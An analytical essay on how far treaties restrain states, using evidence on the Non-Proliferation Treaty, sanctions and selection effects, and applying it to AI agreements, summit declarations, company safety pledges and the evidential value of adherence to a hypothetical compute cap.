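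Suppose 50 governments would start a programme if nobody threatened them, and 40 of them depend heavily on the United States. The United States then threatens sanctions. Of the 40, 38 drop the idea and two go ahead because they don't believe the threat. The other ten governments also go ahead. The United States sanctions all 12, and only the two dependent states give in. An observer who counted only the sanctions imposed would see them work in 2 of 12 cases (17 per cent), although the threat or use of sanctions prevented or ended 40 of the 50 programmes (80 per cent).

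A low success rate is not evidence for this account, because sanctions that deterred nobody could also have one. Miller instead tests a prediction that dependence should hold states back only once the threat of sanctions is believable. He dates that to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that under these laws the president must issue a formal finding when there is reliable information about a violation, and cannot decline to apply them. One of these laws, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of aid and trade.

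Miller tested the prediction on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, comparing the years before and after 1976. In the book, he measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. States that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the laws were in place. In a dissertation on the same subject, Miller (2014) concludes that this deterrent effect largely explains the decline in proliferation.

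Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. It names Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended much on the United States. Syria probably belongs on the list too, and it did not depend on the United States either.

The few successes also roughly fit the argument. Sanctions on a programme already under way should work only if the government had underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan had started before Congress passed the laws and did not expect punishment. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced sanctions from many countries, not just the United States. But there are so few successes that coding one or two cases differently could break this pattern.

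Research on sanctions in general supports the same conclusion. Nooruddin modelled the decision to impose sanctions together with their success, and found that the unmeasured factors that make sanctions more likely to be imposed also make them less likely to work. Von Stein used the same kind of selection model for Article VIII, so Nooruddin's has similar weaknesses, but here it supports the view that a policy works better than it appears to.

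Solingen's theory is a possible rival explanation for why states that depend on the United States abstain. She argues that governments that build their economies on trade have little use for a bomb anyway, and such governments tend to depend on the United States. But her theory doesn't explain why dependence came to matter more in the late 1970s. That timing is the best part of Miller's evidence, and most of his reviewers' doubts are about it.

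### What else changed in the 1970s

One of those reviewers was Matthew Fuhrmann, whose own study with Lupu had concluded that the NPT had a large effect. He points out that the treaty entered into force in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line of 1976. Miller did control for whether each state had ratified, and found that both ratification and dependence lowered the odds of pursuing a bomb. But the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of states that had not ratified it, and a variable for the years after 1976 would capture some of that change. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 would not help much, because the two periods are nearly the same.

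In reply, Miller notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the American laws did not. This is good evidence against the idea that the treaty's existence alone was enough to prevent programmes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of membership, because none of the four had ratified the treaty when its programme began.

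Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that the suppliers' export controls date from about the same time as the American laws. Miller doubts that these controls explain the pattern. The Soviet Union, Japan and the large European suppliers all took part, so the controls should have slowed every buyer, not only friends of the United States. He adds that European allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and that there is no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards. American pressure on the sellers may have contributed to that decline, in which case the controls and the sanctions were partly the same policy.

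The United States also made exceptions. Jayita Sarkar lists several in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. The Carter administration used waivers to keep sending nuclear fuel to India, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both, then waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. Bell (2023) argues that domestic political consensus gave American commitments their long-term credibility. Repeated waivers should have damaged that credibility, at least with governments that thought Washington might one day need their help too.

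Macdonald's other criticism is harder to answer. Most of Miller's documents are American, so he often infers what other governments believed from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the threats but carried on because it feared that the United States would abandon it anyway or thought it could keep its work secret. Miller accepts the point and explains that few of the relevant foreign files are open and that he could not read all the languages.

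Dependence also mixes threats with rewards. American troops give Washington something to withdraw, but they also protect the host country, which then has less need for a bomb. Andrew Coe argues in his review that inducements, like sanctions, should work whenever they are believable and large enough. He thinks American offers failed to move France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. Miller says he never claimed inducements were weaker in general, and that a formal alliance might have changed Pakistan's mind.

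Even if Miller is entirely right, his evidence gives the treaty's defenders only limited support. It suggests that some states without a programme were holding back under pressure, which undermines the claim that members simply never wanted a bomb. But that pressure came from American law. If the same sanctions would have hit a state just as hard outside the treaty, it would have held back without joining. In the equation given at the start, *m₀* would then be low and the treaty's own contribution small.

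But the treaty may have made the sanctions stronger. Fuhrmann suggests that it clarifies what states should not do, which makes punishment easier to justify and helps to get other countries to join in. Also, the American laws apply to "non-nuclear-weapon states", a category from the treaty. So part of the effect that Miller attributes to sanctions could be due to the NPT, but nobody has measured how much.

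### How one promise affects the neighbours

The treaty could also work by changing what states believe about each other. If governments comply only when they expect enough others to, as Kaplow argues, inspections make cheating riskier for a government that is considering it. They also reassure its neighbours that it probably won't cheat, which makes the neighbours less likely to cheat.

A state's membership can matter even if the state has no interest in the bomb. The treaty doesn't change what such a state does, but its neighbours can't observe its intentions directly, and its membership gives them some evidence.

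Suppose there are 100 pairs of neighbouring states, each with one state to the east and one to the west. The western states will never join the treaty. None of them wants a bomb for its own sake, but each will start a programme if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its eastern neighbour wants one. The treaty constrains none of the eastern states, because 30 of them want a bomb and will pursue it whether or not they join, and the other 70 never will.

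Without a treaty, a western state cannot tell whether its eastern neighbour wants a bomb. It puts the chance at 30 per cent, the share of all eastern states that do, and starts a programme. With a treaty, 63 of the 70 uninterested eastern states join, and so do 6 of the 30 that want a bomb. Only about 9 per cent of the 69 members therefore want one, and the western states next to members feel safe enough not to start programmes. Of the 31 eastern states that stay out, 24 want a bomb, and their western neighbours still start programmes.

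The treaty has prevented 69 programmes, all of them in states that never joined. A researcher comparing members with non-members would find 6 programmes among 69 members (9 per cent) and 55 among 131 non-members (42 per cent), a gap of 33 points. If the western states had not been reassured, 95 per cent of non-members would have had a programme, and the gap would have been 86 points. The treaty narrowed the gap by preventing programmes in non-member states.

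The treaty stopped no programmes among its members and about 70 elsewhere, but the 33-point gap, taken at face value, would imply that it stopped about 23 among its members. Correcting for selection makes the estimate worse. A researcher who knew exactly which eastern states wanted a bomb, and compared members with non-members that also wanted one, would find no effect at all. Even assigning membership by lottery, as Bressler imagines, would not solve this problem.

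The effect can also be the reverse, because a state that stays out of the treaty alarms its neighbours. Of the eastern non-members in this example, 77 per cent want a bomb. Suppose the western states were calmer, and would start a programme only if they thought the chance that a neighbour wanted a bomb was above 40 per cent.

| | Programmes without the treaty | Programmes with the treaty |
|---|---|---|
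| Eastern states | 30 | 30 |
| Western states that act above 20 per cent | 100 | 31 |
| Western states that act above 40 per cent | 0 | 31 |

In the bottom row, the treaty causes 31 programmes by revealing which states refuse to join. Defenders of the NPT who argue that it reassures governments should therefore also count the alarm that holdouts cause them. Whether the treaty helps on balance depends on how worried governments would have been without it.

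Not every treaty has effects of this kind. Kaplow notes that a government's mistreatment of its own citizens gives other governments little direct reason to mistreat theirs. Comparing members of the torture convention with non-members therefore probably doesn't miss such effects, though it may be misleading for other reasons. In trade, arms control and some environmental agreements, by contrast, one state's conduct changes what the others stand to gain.

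The strength of the effect for nuclear weapons is uncertain. Kaplow found that members were more likely to seek a bomb after others had broken the rules, which suggests that the effect exists. American intelligence analysts also expected one state's bomb to affect another's plans. In 1963 they judged that a Chinese test probably would not lead India to start a weapons programme. But in 1964, just after China tested, they put the chance that India would seek nuclear weapons at better than even.

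But such forecasts often failed. In a 1957 memorandum, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) called it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France built a bomb on its own. West Germany did not follow when France built one. Coe finds a tension in Miller's book on this point. Miller argues that the United States stopped most other states from getting nuclear weapons even after six had them, which implies that each new bomb had only a modest influence on the rest. If a neighbour's bomb gives a state only a modest reason to build its own, a neighbour's promise to stay unarmed probably gives it only a modest reason to refrain. Each new bomb may instead have had a strong influence that American pressure counteracted.

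### What several agreements reveal together

Because nearly every state belongs to the NPT, membership reveals little about how states differ. Kaplow argues in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that the optional agreements around it may reveal more. He imagines three states that would accept a little, a fair amount or a lot of some policy, and three treaties of increasing strictness. All three states join the weakest treaty, two join the next, and only one joins the strictest. An observer who looks at all three treaties can therefore rank the states by how much of the policy they would accept, which the weakest treaty alone would not show.

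Inspection varies among NPT members. Members should bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but the average delay has been nearly ten years. In 1995 only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force. Some states with little nuclear material accept a less demanding version, and others add the Additional Protocol. Kaplow counts seven possible arrangements, from no inspection to the strictest, and each applies to some members.

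He combined 22 agreements on nuclear weapons and nuclear security into a single score for each state in each year, much as Lupu did with treaties in general. NPT membership was only moderately informative. The United States fell from 27th in 1990 to 111th in 2010, mostly because other states joined more agreements and it did not. Only four states scored lower than India in 1990, but 36 did in 2010, although India had tested nuclear weapons in the meantime and was still outside the NPT.

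Kaplow also looked at how other governments treated states that had nuclear weapons or a programme to get them between 1957 and 2001. States with more supportive scores were less likely to face threatened or actual sanctions, or plans for a military attack on their nuclear sites. A treaty that only screens states can therefore still affect how they treat each other. The evidence is thin, since governments threatened or imposed the relevant sanctions on only 11 states. Kaplow found no significant result for actual attacks, which were very rare.

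This effect may not help non-proliferation. If other states go easier on a violator that has joined many agreements, a government that plans to cheat has a reason to join them as cover. Kaplow counts 18 states, besides the five that the treaty recognises, that have sought nuclear weapons since 1940, nine of them while they were NPT members. Lenient treatment of members would also weaken the deterrent that Miller describes. Information from screening may help peaceful states trust each other while reducing the penalties a few others face for breaking the rules.

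### Bringing in reluctant states

The United States worked hard to bring unwilling states into the NPT. Had only willing states joined, the treaty would have had little to restrain. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that American effort explains much of the treaty's growth. States with close ties to the American-led order usually needed little persuasion. Those with weaker ties held out longer, and Washington had to offer them rewards or threaten them. On this account, the date a state joined partly reflects how easily the United States could influence it, so the date is a poorer guide to how much the state wanted a bomb than the sceptics assume.

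Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, agree about the pressure but not the motive. They cite Gibbons among scholars who think the United States sincerely saw non-proliferation as good for everyone. In their view, it wanted to protect its position after the Cold War, because only nuclear weapons could let weaker states resist it. They also think the collapse of the Soviet Union made pressure more effective, since states could no longer threaten to change sides.

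The number of states joining the treaty rose from 28 in the 1980s to 51 in the 1990s. The 51 included China, France, Argentina and Brazil, but also a number of new countries that had emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, so the increase overstates the effect of pressure. Some of the evidence of that effect comes from the states under pressure, which is rare in this field. Julio Carasales, an Argentine diplomat, attributed his country's decision to the rise of a single dominant power and to strong American pressure. A Brazilian official spoke of a "rapprochement with the order that had won".

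These statements explain why the two countries signed, but not why neither has a bomb, since both had already given up their presumed programmes. If American pressure affected what these governments wanted, it must have done so earlier.

The campaign to make the treaty permanent raises a different problem. The NPT was to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons had insisted on this time limit in the 1960s so that they could demand progress on disarmament. Indonesia wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time, and Venezuela proposed only five. The United States wanted to extend it permanently and without conditions.

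An extension needed the votes of a majority of all members, not just those present, and only 84 of the 140 had attended the previous conference. American officials got the 1995 meeting moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats, and arranged flights and hotels for leaders from the Pacific islands. The American delegation grew to 58 people, from 25 a decade earlier. Shortly before the conference, the American secretary of state mentioned publicly that an American aid package had saved Mexico's economy. Mexico had opposed an indefinite extension but did not block it. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely by consensus, accompanied by non-binding promises on disarmament.

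Until 1995, a government could sign the treaty and hope that it would lapse. That year, the members made it permanent for all of them on the same day, so no state selected itself into the change. If permanence made governments less interested in keeping the option of building nuclear weapons, a comparison between states would not reveal the effect, because no members remained on the old terms.

Craig and colleagues write that, apart from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, no state is known to have started a nuclear weapons programme since the end of the Cold War, and they think American dominance largely explains this. Syria probably started one too. A bigger problem is that, by Miller's count, states had mostly stopped starting programmes by 1980, a decade before that dominance began. American dominance explains the late accessions and the extension better than it explains the shortage of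 new programmes.

### An effect without a trace

A strong objection to these arguments is that if an effect leaves no trace in any comparison, people can claim it for any treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bans nuclear weapons on the Moon, and no state has put any there, whether or not it joined. A defender could say that the treaty kept both members and non-members from ever wanting to. Hardly anyone would believe this, but no comparison could refute it.

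Some arguments for the NPT deserve this criticism. If a defender counts a low success rate for sanctions as a sign of deterrence, but would have counted a high one as a sign that sanctions work, the rate doesn't support the defender's case. The criticism also applies to the argument that states were ready to follow each other in building the bomb, and that the treaty must have stopped them because they didn't. It is less fair to Miller and Kaplow, whose theories have implications that could have turned out to be false.

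If American laws deterred dependent states, those states should have stopped starting programmes soon after the laws passed, and on the whole they did. But Müller and Schmidt find that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities was already falling in the 1960s, which suggests that the laws were not the only cause. Periods when the threat of sanctions appeared to weaken would be a better test. Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s and quickly waived most of its sanctions in 1998, so other dependent states should have become bolder. Yet Miller reports that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s. Either these exceptions did little to weaken the threat, or something else was restraining the allies.

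Deterrence should be strongest where a state has most to lose, so another check is to compare states by how much they depend on the United States. Researchers could run a placebo test like the one Chaudoin and colleagues used for the WTO, to see whether dependence after 1976 also predicts restraint in matters that the sanctions laws did not cover. If it does, dependent states are probably just more cautious in general. Researchers could also follow one state as its dependence changes. However, a cut in American aid or troops both reduces what Washington can threaten to take away and makes the state less safe, so either effect could explain a new interest in the bomb.

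Internal records would be the most convincing evidence, especially those of states that refrained from seeking nuclear weapons. A finance ministry's estimate of what sanctions would cost, written before anyone had started a weapons programme, would show that deterrence had begun early. Evidence of reassurance should be in the files of a member's neighbours. Intelligence services regularly estimate what their rivals are planning, and the American estimates about India show that such judgements can change within a year. If the treaty reassured states, their intelligence services should have judged a rival less likely to seek nuclear weapons after it ratified or let inspectors in.

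A statistical version of this test would compare non-members with one another. Non-members should have started fewer nuclear weapons programmes if their rivals had joined the treaty than if they had not. The comparison requires many non-members, which existed only in the treaty's early decades, and rivals that joined for reasons unrelated to conditions in their region. Argentina and Brazil would not qualify, because they had begun to cooperate on nuclear matters before either joined.

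## The record of AI agreements and pledges so far

AI has no equivalent of the NPT. The one binding treaty devoted to AI is not yet in force, and the declarations governments have endorsed at summits commit them to very little. Companies have promised more, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept some of these promises.

### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China, India and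 Russia cannot yet sign, because signature is open only to Council members, the EU and states that helped to draft the text.

The EU ratified the convention in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but nobody else had by late October. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing.

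The convention required little change from the EU, the only party that has ratified it. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted about three months before signing. Ratification might still make the AI Act harder to repeal. The convention also gives other parties wide discretion, since it excludes national defence and lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. Norway chose to apply the convention's own principles to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

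### Summit declarations

Governments have also held a series of summits on AI, most of which ended with a nonbinding declaration. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have each signed some of these declarations but not others.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
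| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to study the risks of AI together and to develop their "respective" policies, which left each free to choose its own. The Seoul declaration called for compatible rules and a larger network of government AI safety institutes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China stayed out in Seoul but did not rule out later summits.

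In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, so the change of government explains the American refusal better than anything the declaration required.

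A year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments. That may be why both the United States and China could accept it. Endorsing such a text shows almost nothing about whether a government would accept limits on AI, and a government that refuses may only dislike the wording.

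### Military AI and the American-Chinese talks

Agreements on military AI follow a similar pattern. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Much of the declaration matched existing US Defense Department policies, so it required little change from the United States.

A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. About 60 states endorsed the document from the Seoul summit in September 2024, though China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries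 do.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which was already American policy. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

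In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Without a definition of a major decision, or any way to inspect the other side's weapons, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether either had broken the promise. The incident channel would at least require something new, since a government would have to tell its main rival about a failure it might prefer to hide. But these announcements don't limit the AI systems that either country may build.

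### What companies promised the White House

Evidence about companies' pledges is a poor guide to how governments would treat a treaty. A company can usually change its pledge by publishing a new version, without anyone else's agreement. It can also go out of business, and a government can order it to comply. But pledges raise the same problem of selection as treaties, since the companies that sign may be those that would have done what the pledge requires anyway.

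In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, label AI-generated images and sound, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words from the White House text. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

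A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. It means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish any. This matters most for the security of model weights, since a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. The average there was either 17 or 23 per cent. (The paper gives both figures, apparently because Palantir scores 0 in the text and 100 in the table.)

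A high score does not prove restraint either. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling images and sound. But half of the 16 companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they met the commitment by default, much as a state with no interest in a bomb complies with the NPT. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway.

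The companies that signed first scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be an example of screening. They think the head start is a less likely explanation, because both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing.

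The date of signing may not explain the scores, though. Six of the seven early signatories had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, by the end of 2024, and these six had the highest scores, averaging 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the companies that signed later. Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024, but its score suggests that large companies with established safety teams did well regardless of when they signed.

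### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed a more demanding pledge, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document stating the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would prevent such risks. The companies were to give details of these thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

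By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The other eight included the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, and the pledge was modelled on them, so it required little new from these three. The other nine published theirs afterwards, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each released a framework or a draft in the ten days or so before the Paris deadline. That timing is probably the best evidence that a pledge on AI has changed what companies do, even if the change was only to publish a document. It is not conclusive, because the EU had just passed a law that would require similar documents from some of the same companies.

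Publishing a framework is also much easier than stopping work on a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so difficulty alone cannot explain the low scores.

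METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the frameworks and for halting deployment in nine. But Stelling and colleagues found that company leaders usually had the final say, and that most pause commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", wording a company can comply with whether or not it pauses.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the earlier and later texts can be compared. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. It published the final version in August, after missing its own deadline, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. That version dropped the promise and said only that xAI "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. In the draft, xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but the final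 version said only that it "may" do so.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version referred only to "historical rates". It also let the company consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors had already released. Neither company clearly explained its changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might weaken its public wording while improving its internal practice, so the revisions alone do not show that either company became less careful.

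### Europe's code and the missing comparison

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an unusual pledge because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. Meta declined, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright.

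No published study appears to compare signatories of any of these pledges with similar companies that did not sign, or to measure a company's conduct before and after it signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest because it covers both signatories and non-signatories, though it does not try to estimate the effect of signing. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows each company's average score, where 4 is an A.

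| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Declined | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | Not published | No public stance | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not published | No public stance | 0.87 |
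| xAI | Signed | Published | One chapter | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not published | No public stance | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Not published | Signed | 0.33 |

The seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments score 1.45 on average and the two that did not score 0.67, a gap of 0.78. But three of the seven already had safety frameworks. Excluding those three lowers the signatories' average to 0.80 and the gap to 0.13. Selection would produce this pattern, but two non-signatories, both Chinese, are far too few for a real test. The experts also graded companies on whether they had signed the pledges, which favours the signatories.

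Companies that signed also did not always rank above those that refused. Mistral signed both pledges and came last, while Meta refused the European code and came fourth. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports Mistral's objection that the institute's approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The article adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns.

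A fair comparison is also getting harder. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Studies of the Seoul commitments after 2025 would have to separate their effect from the law's, much as studies of the NPT have to allow for the export controls of the 1970s.

### Promises that became expensive

Several companies banned military uses of their AI, but governments then wanted to buy it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed such bans between 2024 and 2026. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

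Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. This is better evidence of restraint than anything in the White House scores, because the company had a real incentive to agree and refused publicly. However, Anthropic set the limit itself, so the case shows a company acting on its stated policy rather than one bound by an agreement with anyone else.

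The limit was also fairly narrow. Journalists later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

Companies have also held back models they considered dangerous. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. A pledge may have contributed to that decision, but a company has other reasons to restrict such a tool, including the risk of lawsuits and the safety of its customers. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June 2026. Within days, the American Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national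 security grounds.

The promise to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous was potentially the most demanding pledge. Anthropic made it unilaterally in its first framework, in September 2023. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe.

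The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A more sympathetic reading is that a pause by one company might achieve little. Kaplow found the same concern among governments that held off joining the NPT until they were confident others would comply. But each company knew it had competitors when it made its promise, and it is hard to see what had changed except that keeping the promise had become more of a burden.

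In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. They would stop only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them has said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it should end.

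## How to read adherence to an AI agreement

Suppose several governments agree to cap the computing power (compute) that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model, and two years later none of them has exceeded it. How strongly this suggests that the agreement restrained them depends on who signed it and what they would have done without it.

### What a clean record is worth

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 would cross the cap if there were no agreement. Six of those 20 sign (30 per cent), as do 72 of the other 80 (90 per cent). Of the 78 signatories, only 6 (7.7 per cent) would have crossed the cap without the agreement.

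Now compare two explanations. If the agreement binds, no signatory crosses. If it does nothing, each signatory has a 7.7 per cent chance of crossing. The evidence from one signatory that stays under the cap is the ratio of the two chances of seeing it do so:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.077) ≈ 1.08

One signatory's adherence is therefore only 1.08 times as likely if the agreement binds as it is under the other explanation. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would now put the probability that the agreement binds at 52 per cent. Adherence by ten signatories is about 2.2 times as likely if the agreement binds, which would raise that probability to 69 per cent.

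Adherence by a single signatory that had an 80 per cent chance of crossing favours "the agreement binds" by 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 to 1, about as much as adherence by 20 ordinary signatories together.

The result for ten signatories also depends on how many tempted states sign. In the table, the share of other states that sign stays at 90 per cent.

| Tempted states that sign | Signatories that would have crossed | Ten adhering signatories favour "it binds" by |
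|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 30% | 7.7% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 60% | 14.3% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 20% | 9.3 to 1 |

In the bottom row, the agreement doesn't screen its members at all, and the same clean record is far stronger evidence of restraint. Inducements that bring in states tempted to cheat, such as a share in a joint research laboratory, would therefore make later compliance more informative and also give the agreement more potential violations to prevent.

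These figures hold only if signatories decide independently. If ten allies would have crossed only together, their ten clean records are no stronger evidence than one, a ratio of 1.08 to 1.

They also assume that states always obey a binding agreement. Suppose instead that it stops nine crossings out of ten. One violation would then favour the hypothesis that the agreement does nothing by 10 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from about 32 adhering signatories. A breach can therefore be quite strong evidence that an agreement does not work, even though a clean record is only weak evidence that it does.

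### Very few states could cross the cap

An AI agreement would have far fewer than 100 relevant members. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

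This rules out the large statistical comparisons that researchers have tried with other treaties. No third state resembles the United States or China closely enough to be a match. Adding 150 more members would not help, because most of them could not have exceeded the cap.

The two main cases are not independent either. If each government stays under the cap only because the other does, their adherence is closer to one observation than two.

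Industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models, so a state adheres only if all its companies do. Suppose a country has five companies, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of crossing the cap if the agreement does not bind. The chance that at least one would cross is then 67 per cent, and a clean national record favours the view that the agreement binds by about 3 to 1. That is better evidence, but it may only show that the government enforces a domestic rule it would have adopted anyway.

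*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) points out that a technology company, unlike an army, can relocate to a country with laxer rules. If the forbidden training moved abroad, the signatory's record would show no violation even though the training continued.

### The temptation changes within months

A government that signs an AI agreement with no plan to cross the cap may want to cross it a year later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their best models, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower secretly resumed work, the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years.

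The other side then has less time to respond, so it must monitor more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact date.

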